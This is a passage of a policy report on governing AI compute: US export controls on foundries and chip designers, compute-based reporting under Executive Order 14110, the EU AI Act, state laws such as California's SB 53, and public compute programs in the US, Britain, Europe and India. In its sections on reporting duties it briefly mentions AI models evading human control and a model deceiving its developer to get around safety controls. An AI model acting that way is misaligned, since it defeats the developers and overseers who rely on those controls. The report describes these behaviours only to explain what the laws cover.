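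The simplest way was for the designer to be on a BIS list of approved companies. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS and other agencies considered each company's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), the designer also had to attest that its chip was below the performance threshold.

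A designer that was not on the list could count as "authorized" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agreed to let the foundry report on it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS meant this status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval to use it, and would lose it 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected about 20 more approved designers as a result.

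Other designers could rely on their chip's transistor count. The foundry could attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packaged the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries. Any of the 24 approved packagers could also attest to this. For chips without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates the transistor count without relying on the designer's word. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. At 90 million per square millimeter, a 300-square-millimeter die counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion, which is over it, so designers can no longer avoid the limit by splitting a large chip into small ones if an honest packager does the final count. The method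 is crude, since a chip's transistor count is a poor measure of what it does. BIS accepted this because a foundry knows its own process and can get the other information it needs from the packager.

### What the foundries report

The foundry must send BIS a quarterly report on authorized designers. The report gives the designer's name and address and, for each restricted or presumed-restricted chip, the product name, the model number if known and the quantity sold. The foundry also fills in a customer vetting form, with questions such as whether a shipping agent appears as the final destination or anyone seems to be overpaying. The first reports, covering February to April 2025, were due by May 31.

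BIS included a reporting duty in a rule meant to deny access to chips. A company could avoid the license requirement by letting its foundry report to BIS, which gave designers a reason to share information they might otherwise have withheld. BIS said it wanted "visibility into companies that are not listed" as approved, and that it placed the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips. The arrangement is efficient because reports from those few foundries can cover a far larger number of designers.

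The reports cover only some AI chips, however. Foundries don't file them for approved designers, who include Nvidia, AMD and Google, or for chips that pass on transistor count alone. BIS therefore learns most about smaller and newer customers, which makes sense for catching another Sophgo but leaves out most of the world's AI compute. The reports are also only as reliable as the foundry's knowledge of its customer. They would help officials spot a pattern, such as a little-known designer suddenly ordering hundreds of thousands of large dies, but only if BIS staff read them and followed up.

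### The November 2026 changes

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed both transistor-count routes to any designer that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any of three groups of countries of concern, which include China. The change is part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with rented computing power. BIS cited the need for "critical oversight" of companies using advanced factories in third countries. The National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to check location and parent company separately, because either is enough to close the routes.

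| Way to overcome the presumption | Quarterly report to BIS | For designers in the affected countries since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | No | Open, but not to companies with a parent in an embargoed country |
| Authorized designer | Yes | Open only with headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests to the count | No | Closed |
| Approved packager attests to the count | No | Closed |

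A Malaysian company that designs a 10-billion-transistor chip for network equipment could previously have had an approved packager confirm the transistor count. Now its foundry must treat the chip as a data-center processor until BIS approves the company or grants a license. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the closed routes, and that South Korean industry feared losing business. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. According to the article, the change targeted Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia and kept their chips below the transistor limit.

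The new rule also requires foundries and packagers to get a license to ship restricted chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. This probably fixed a weakness in the January 2025 rule, which relied on a worldwide license requirement in the diffusion framework, a broader set of chip controls that BIS had issued days earlier and said in May 2025 it would not enforce. For about eighteen months, a foundry shipping a presumed-restricted chip to a country outside the older controls may have faced little risk of penalties. The change also burdens some allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel can't be authorized, so those making advanced chips faced immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

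### Chinese output in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its controls had significantly reduced China's ability to make advanced computing chips, but Chinese production has grown since 2022. By 2023 SMIC, the country's leading foundry, was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei phones, two generations beyond BIS's 16/14-nanometer threshold. In December 2025 TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone, denser than the earlier one but still short of the 5-nanometer processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. SMIC made these chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines by passing wafers through older machines more often.

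Production volume seems to be the tighter constraint on Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Even if all of them were 910Cs, Huawei's best at the time, they would match only about 150,000 Nvidia H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Google's TPU capacity in April 2026 was roughly 25 times as large, though that was an accumulated stock rather than one year's production. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and some private analysts put Huawei's output several times higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, but that plan is weak evidence of what its suppliers delivered.

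The TSMC dies make all of these figures hard to interpret. A 910C contains two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million chips, five times Kessler's figure for 2025. Huawei could have shipped Ascends from this stock even if SMIC had produced very few. Huawei's sales are therefore weak evidence of how well the equipment controls worked, and a rise in 2026 could come from better Chinese factories or from faster use of old dies. The same problem affects memory, because Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 ban.

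It is also hard to say which government's controls held SMIC back. Its greatest obstacle to catching up with TSMC is probably the lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch had withheld since 2019. The later controls on immersion machines, parts and service should matter more for how many 7-nanometer chips China can make, and their effect should grow as its existing equipment wears out. Chinese toolmakers are working to replace the foreign machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine but that it had not yet produced a working chip, which the government wanted it to do by 2028.

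## Reporting duties triggered by training compute

The US government learned little from the chip bans about who was training AI models at home. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. This was the most direct attempt of the period to find out who was training which models in the United States. The duty was a visibility measure, since it did not change anyone's access to chips, and a company that reported an enormous training run could go ahead with it.

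### What the order required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, placed one reporting duty on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task. It counted as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that kept ordinary users away from these abilities.

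These companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attack. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected those weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, and any fixes they made.

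A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether a company, another organization or an individual. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This brought in cloud companies that trained no models of their own. (A further clause, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, called for separate regulations.)

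Officials can't test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists, so Executive Order 14110 set interim reporting thresholds based on compute, which the Commerce Department could later replace. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. In practice, the duty to report a model depended on these thresholds rather than on whether the model was dangerous. A computing cluster also had to be reported if its machines were in a single data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

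Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from "any person" when it needs that information to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. BIS already used this power to survey defense suppliers. Willful refusal to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford a training run of this size, but the prison term might worry its executives.

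### The January 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write. Two developers could therefore use very different questions to test whether their models help with cyberattacks, and both report successful tests.

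Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The reporting duty could serve only part of that aim, because it gave officials a developer's own test results but no power under the order to delay a release if the results were bad.

BIS's later notices don't name the companies surveyed or summarize their answers, so outsiders can't judge how complete the answers were. The survey still counts as having operated, because officials used it to collect data. But BIS could survey only companies it already knew about, and could ask only about their situation at one point in time.

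### The proposed quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on September 9, 2024 that would have made the data collection permanent. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot. The rule would have required companies above the thresholds to report without being asked.

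Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would send BIS a short email every quarter to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

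A developer that decided in February to start a large training run in August would have to include it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would therefore hear of the run about four months before it began. If the company did nothing reportable afterward, it would still have to confirm this by email for seven more quarters, or nearly two years.

The proposal raised the cluster test's minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. Without that condition, a company could not have avoided reporting by dividing its chips between neighboring buildings joined by fast enough links. A separate survey would have covered biological models.

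BIS also changed the wording of the model threshold, perhaps without meaning to change its scope. The order covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total. The proposed regulation, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), covered a training run of that size. Developers train models in stages, and a company that used 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and the same again on later refinement would have exceeded the threshold in total but not in either stage alone. The regulation defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns, which could mean one stage or all of them together.

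The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in China. BIS would have learned most about developers the US government could already contact, and nothing directly about the foreign rivals its chip bans were meant to hold back.

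BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The zero is surprising because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, and it suggests that the agency either didn't know whether any company had crossed them or didn't want to reveal it. The duty was designed for the next generation of models, since the 10^26 threshold was, according to BIS, above "all or virtually all models in use".

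### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The thresholds are easier to picture in chips. Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without the shortcut of skipping zeros, which the proposed rule excluded. The number of H100s in a cluster at the threshold is therefore:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

A figure from a later export rule gives nearly the same answer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 per chip. Dividing that by 16 bits gives 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip, so the cluster would need 100,000 chips.

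However, the H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so only about 50,000 chips reach the threshold at that precision. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a bit length. The TPP formula in the chip controls had solved this problem a year earlier, but BIS carried over only the formula's way of counting multiply-accumulates. BIS and an owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have disagreed over whether the owner had anything to report.

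How long such a cluster needs for a reportable training run depends on its utilization, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. The formula is:

Training time = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization)

At 40 percent utilization, a reasonable assumption for a large run, 10^26 operations take 10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30 percent, they take 39 days. The table assumes 16-bit operations and 40 percent utilization.

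| Training run | Time on a cluster at the US threshold | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations (US threshold for biological models) | 42 minutes | 33 |
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 2.9 days | 3,250 |
| 10^26 operations (US and Californian threshold) | 29 days | 32,500 |

A developer willing to wait three months could complete a reportable run on a cluster about a third the size of the smallest one that had to be reported. The developer would have had to notify BIS of the run, but the owner of the chips would not have had to report the cluster. A university department could reach the biological threshold, which may explain why BIS wanted to handle biological models separately.

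These quantities have also become more common. Scaling up the 20,000-chip example from Sastry and colleagues gives roughly 130 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and the New Carlisle site could draw about eight times as much in November 2026. Fixed thresholds would by now cover many more sites than BIS had in mind in 2024. The order required the Commerce Department to update them regularly. Raising them would have kept the number of reports manageable, but officials would have stopped receiving reports on models as capable as those that had worried them before.

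### Objections and replies

The most serious legal objection was that Biden had stretched a defense law to regulate a civilian industry. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, pointed out that concerns such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War national defense law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the proposed rule an abuse of that law and asked BIS to withdraw it.

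BIS answered that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which American companies could supply advanced models, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It justified asking about dangerous abilities by arguing that defense companies had to prepare for adversaries who used similar models. The law's history also gives this reading some support. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, notes that Congress has considerably widened the act's scope since the Korean War, when presidents used it only for defense production.

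BIS probably had the stronger argument on collecting information, because section 705 is broad and expressly allows studies of industry. Its case was weaker against developers that sold nothing to the military and had no plans to. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide the question.

Companies complained more about the work involved. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the order's general aims but wrote in its comment that quarterly reports would be a significant operational burden (SIIA 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The proposal was unclear about this. Its regulatory text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which are single events, but its introduction also mentioned companies that "possess" one.

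BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company that runs tens of thousands of chips. The estimate may be too low, since the regulation let BIS ask about matters beyond the listed topics and nobody could know in advance how much more it would ask. Even if the true burden were ten times as large, it alone would be a poor reason to reject the rule. Companies' worry about repeated questions on unreleased products is more understandable.

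The Chamber also asked BIS to keep the reports secure, confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Defense Production Act already bars publication unless the president determines that withholding the information would harm national defense. This ban protects trade secrets from competitors who might request them, but not from hackers. Reports on where the largest clusters are and how developers guard their model weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

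Others thought BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The comment recommended fuller reports on red-team tests and a confidential channel for employees. A developer chooses which of its tests to describe and how, so employees' accounts would have given officials some way to check the developer's report. The comment also proposed a chip registry to track large collections of hardware.

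Another objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised it in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety plans, audits and incident reports from developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His point grows stronger every year as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

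The objection is much stronger against a rule that restricts models than against one that only requires developers to report on them. A reporting threshold determines which developers must answer questions, and those questions can address abilities directly. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has only done some extra paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold go unnoticed, which is a real weakness, and the order's lower threshold for biological models corrected it only in that field. But compute has a practical advantage over every measure of ability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Without a measure like this, officials could not have asked for notice of planned runs.

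### Revocation and what replaced it

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted its requirements for AI developers. The Biden administration had never finalized the reporting rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that a general freeze on new regulations also paused the proposal. The group, which advocates for AI safeguards, thought the proposal was unlikely to survive in its existing form because some Republicans in Congress objected to the use of the Defense Production Act.

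The quarterly reports therefore remained a proposal, and the survey lapsed after one round. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the older order that delegated the act's powers to the Commerce Department, so BIS could have sent another survey in February 2025 if the new administration had wanted one.

Officials have not said publicly what happened to the answers to the 2024 survey. The revocation of Biden's order did not require BIS to destroy them, so BIS may still have them. The revocation also gave BIS no reason to publish the answers, because the act's confidentiality rules don't depend on the order. The answers are less useful now, since plans from January 2024 describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

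The federal government became interested in advanced models again in 2026, partly because Anthropic announced in April that it was limiting the release of a model that could find and exploit software flaws. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which developers give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials use classified tests of cyber abilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which models qualify.

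This approach answers Newsom's objection, since a small model with dangerous skills can qualify. But officials can test a model only after someone submits it, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The order also does not provide for notice of planned training runs or clusters, so officials learn about a model only once it is nearly ready.

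Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the voluntary testing section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Biden's reporting duty was none of these, so a future administration could bring it back without contradicting that clause, although little suggests that the current one wants to.

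### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union's reporting duty is in a statute, the AI Act, which has outlasted the American order. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used a total of more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate the total before they begin a large training run, so the Commission can receive a notice while the model is still in training.

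The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it counts all stages of training together, which avoids the ambiguity in the BIS proposal. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its abilities or number of users.

Besides notifying regulators, a provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers the model in the EU, so they cover both American and Chinese developers, whereas the BIS proposal was limited to US persons and companies. A developer that keeps a model out of the European market has none of these duties, however large the training run.

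For the first year, the Commission could receive notices but could not fine anyone under these provisions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many of the best-known older systems do not have to comply yet.

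### California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It kept the compute threshold he had criticized. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or begun to do so, and the count includes later refinement. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, have additional duties. (The same law provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute.)

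The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what developers must report. All developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Large developers must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

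That last duty is unusual because most safety rules apply only at release, and companies often use a new model themselves for months before then. It gives California some information about that period, but the state receives no advance notice of training runs, and the summaries contain each developer's own assessment of itself. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a hundred times the fine available under the Defense Production Act but still small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

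New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure. Several such laws may create more paperwork for developers than the single federal report that industry groups opposed in 2024.

| | Compute threshold | What officials receive | Position in December 2026 |
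|---|---|---|---|
| US survey and proposed rule | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 per second | Training plans, security measures, test results, cluster locations | One survey completed; no final rule; order revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notice of large models, incident reports, documents on request | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Incident reports and risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
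| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Models without clusters

Biden's order required reports on both AI models and the computers used to train them. The later European and Californian laws require reports only on models. This makes them easier to evade than the order would have been, because officials who receive reports only from developers can't readily tell whether a developer has failed to report.

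Suppose a cloud company reports a cluster of 120,000 H100s in Texas, and a developer that rents it reports a training run there. Officials can compare the two reports. If the developer reports nothing, officials still know about the cluster and can ask the cloud company what it is being used for. A regulator that hears only from developers has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers or product announcements to learn of an unreported run. Those sources may be enough while the few companies at the frontier advertise their models, but they are less likely to reveal a company that trains a model for its own use.

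Hardware reporting has continued mainly as part of export controls. Foundries already had to report on some chip designers, and BIS added another duty in November 2026, when it began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the license but must report monthly, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Katten. Other governments have begun to seek similar information. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said that same month that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

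These reports are meant to show whether chips are reaching China. They cover an American company's servers in Johor, in southern Malaysia, but the same company can build a cluster ten times as large in Ohio without reporting it to BIS. Section 4.2 was written to find clusters like the one in Ohio, but since January 2025 no federal rule based on compute has required their owners to report them.

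## Public computers and subsidized access

Executive Order 14110, which created the US reporting duties, also told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, to start a program giving researchers access to compute. Unlike an export ban, this program allocates compute by supplying it. Britain, the EU and India also set up programs. All were responding to the fact that private companies own most AI chips. Sastry and colleagues wrote that the gap in compute between companies and universities was one reason professors were leaving for industry, which could leave fewer people to train graduate students or check companies' claims.

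These programs mostly allocate compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so running one GPU for a year takes 8,760 GPU-hours.

### The US pilot

The NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a two-year pilot that relied mainly on existing government-funded supercomputers and donations. The pilot was meant for researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. Researchers apply with a project, and staff match them with a suitable machine or donated service. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and a million GPU-hours from another donor, enough to run about 114 GPUs for a year.

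*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the first six computing resources could together perform 3.77 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. CSET equated this with about 5,000 H100s. It seems to have used a slower version of the chip, because at the H100's usual 16-bit speed the total is about 3,800. Researchers could use only part of this capacity because the machines also served other sciences. The time set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's reporting threshold for a single model.

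Nearly 88 percent of the original pool's capacity came from one machine, Summit, which the government planned to retire in October 2024. Without Summit, the pool was equivalent to roughly 600 H100s by CSET's conversion, although partners later added other resources. Unlike an export ban, which stays in force until someone changes it, a public computer wears out, and the government has to fund a replacement every few years.

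The pilot continued after the order that started it had ended. Government Executive (2026) reported that it had been due to expire in January 2026 and was becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center, which will coordinate the providers, build a single portal and train users, rather than to buy a large stock of chips. The task force that designed NAIRR had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has not authorized the program in statute, though MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

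California's public cluster, CalCompute, is still only a proposal. SB 53, the state's 2025 AI law, provides for a consortium to design it and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, but does not fund any chips.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain bought its own supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes two of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor, and has been fully open to users since August 2025. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on the pair by 2030.

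The UK government provides the compute for free, but companies usually have to contribute their own money. In the main 2026 competition, the free compute could cover at most 70 percent of a small company's project costs, and at most 35 percent for a medium-sized company developing a product. Academic projects had no such limit.

That competition, described in the UK government's *AI open access call*, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals each, and those who missed the review deadline were disqualified. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier got priority, and a partly random draw could decide among proposals in the middle tier. The lottery is sensible because reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. But the criteria included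 previous use of GPUs, which favors teams that already have some access.

Start-ups can apply separately through the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which offers up to a million GPU-hours to each company it backs. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much if it served nobody else. Applicants have an incentive to request more free compute than they need, so the total probably overstates demand, but even half of it would overwhelm the program.

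The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promised over £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. By July 2026, DSIT and the national research funder had paid for a third machine, Zenith, in Cambridge. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites organizations to host a £750 million system whose first phase should open in early 2028, so most of the promised expansion is still to come.

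### Europe's AI factories

The EU's "AI factories" are public supercomputing centers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and participating countries, had selected 19 by October 2025, and the European Commission puts the investment in AI factories and their supercomputers at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. Some run on existing machines, such as Leonardo in Italy, which has 13,824 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In January 2026, *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) listed ten factories whose new systems were yet to come, including Stuttgart's, which was in procurement.

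Industrial users have three routes to EuroHPC supercomputers, all free to small and medium-sized AI companies. The two routes with smaller awards are first-come, first-served. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national supercomputing center, lists a decision time of two working days for the smallest awards and two weeks after the deadline for the largest. The last column of the table shows how many chips the largest award on each route could keep running continuously for the longest period allowed.

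| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | 5 |
| UK Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in 3 months | 9 |
| UK open access call (2026) | Researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 160 |
| EU Playground | New users and small companies | 5,000 in up to 3 months | 2 |
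| EU Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 in 3 months | 23 |
| EU Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million in up to 12 months | 274 |

Companies can get only a fraction of the machines' full capacity. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* says the partnership controls between 35 and 50 percent of the capacity of its supercomputers, depending on the type of machine, and the hosts control the rest. Industrial AI users can have up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's part, according to Adra (2025), a European AI industry association. If both upper limits applied to Leonardo, these users could get at most 15 percent of it, or about 2,070 A100s, equivalent to about 650 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

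### India's subsidized rentals

The Indian government instead left most of the chips privately owned. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, cloud companies bid to offer GPUs at fixed prices. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply through a portal, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill. It budgeted about ₹4,560 crore (roughly $550 million) for compute over five years. By late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 GPUs, at an average subsidized price of around ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. In February 2026 the IT minister said the government would add 20,000 more.

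India's total can't be compared directly with Britain's. It counts chips of several makes and speeds that companies have offered to rent out, and some of them would have been in Indian data centers anyway. The subsidy changes who uses the chips. Because users pay part of the price, they have less reason to request hours they don't need, but a university group with no budget may be unable to pay even the subsidized price.

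Sastry and colleagues point out that paying for time on private clouds is quicker than building a public machine but can strengthen the largest cloud companies. The same risk applies to NAIRR's donated credits, since a student who learns on free Microsoft or Nvidia services may well become a paying customer later. India reduced the risk by signing up many domestic providers.

### Public machines and one private cluster

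DSIT gives the capacity of its first two machines as 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 quintillion operations per second. This figure is more than five times the NAIRR pilot's 3.77 quintillion, but the two use different measures. Isambard-AI's chips reach about 21 quintillion only if one counts 8-bit operations and includes the extra speed from skipping zeros. On CSET's 16-bit measure, they reach about 5.4 quintillion.

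Counting in H100 equivalents avoids the problem. Each GH200 counts as about one H100, so Isambard-AI has some 5,450. Dawn's Intel chips are somewhat slower, but even if each equaled an H100, the two machines together would have fewer than 6,500. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a private tally of GPU clusters, lists 200,000 chips of the H100's generation at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI has. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so Britain's two machines held about 0.04 percent of the total.

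The planned expansion won't close the gap. DSIT's target for 2030 is 420 AI exaFLOPS, or about 106,000 H100s if the department keeps counting the same way. The whole national resource would then be about half the size of Colossus 1, and barely larger than the smallest cluster that Biden's order required owners to report. Europe's biggest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, about an eighth as many chips as Colossus 1, and also has to serve climate modelers and other scientists. The Commission's plan for "AI gigafactories", announced in February 2025, is more ambitious, with about 100,000 advanced chips at each of up to five sites.

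Public computers are far too small to compete in training leading models, but they can support a good deal of independent research on AI. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half, and the largest award in the 2026 competition amounts to only about 2 × 10^24 operations. A university group that wants to study how a model represents a lie, or how easily someone can strip out its safeguards, can download an existing model and often needs only a few dozen chips. Academics still can't repeat a frontier developer's experiments at full scale.

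### Steering compute toward safety

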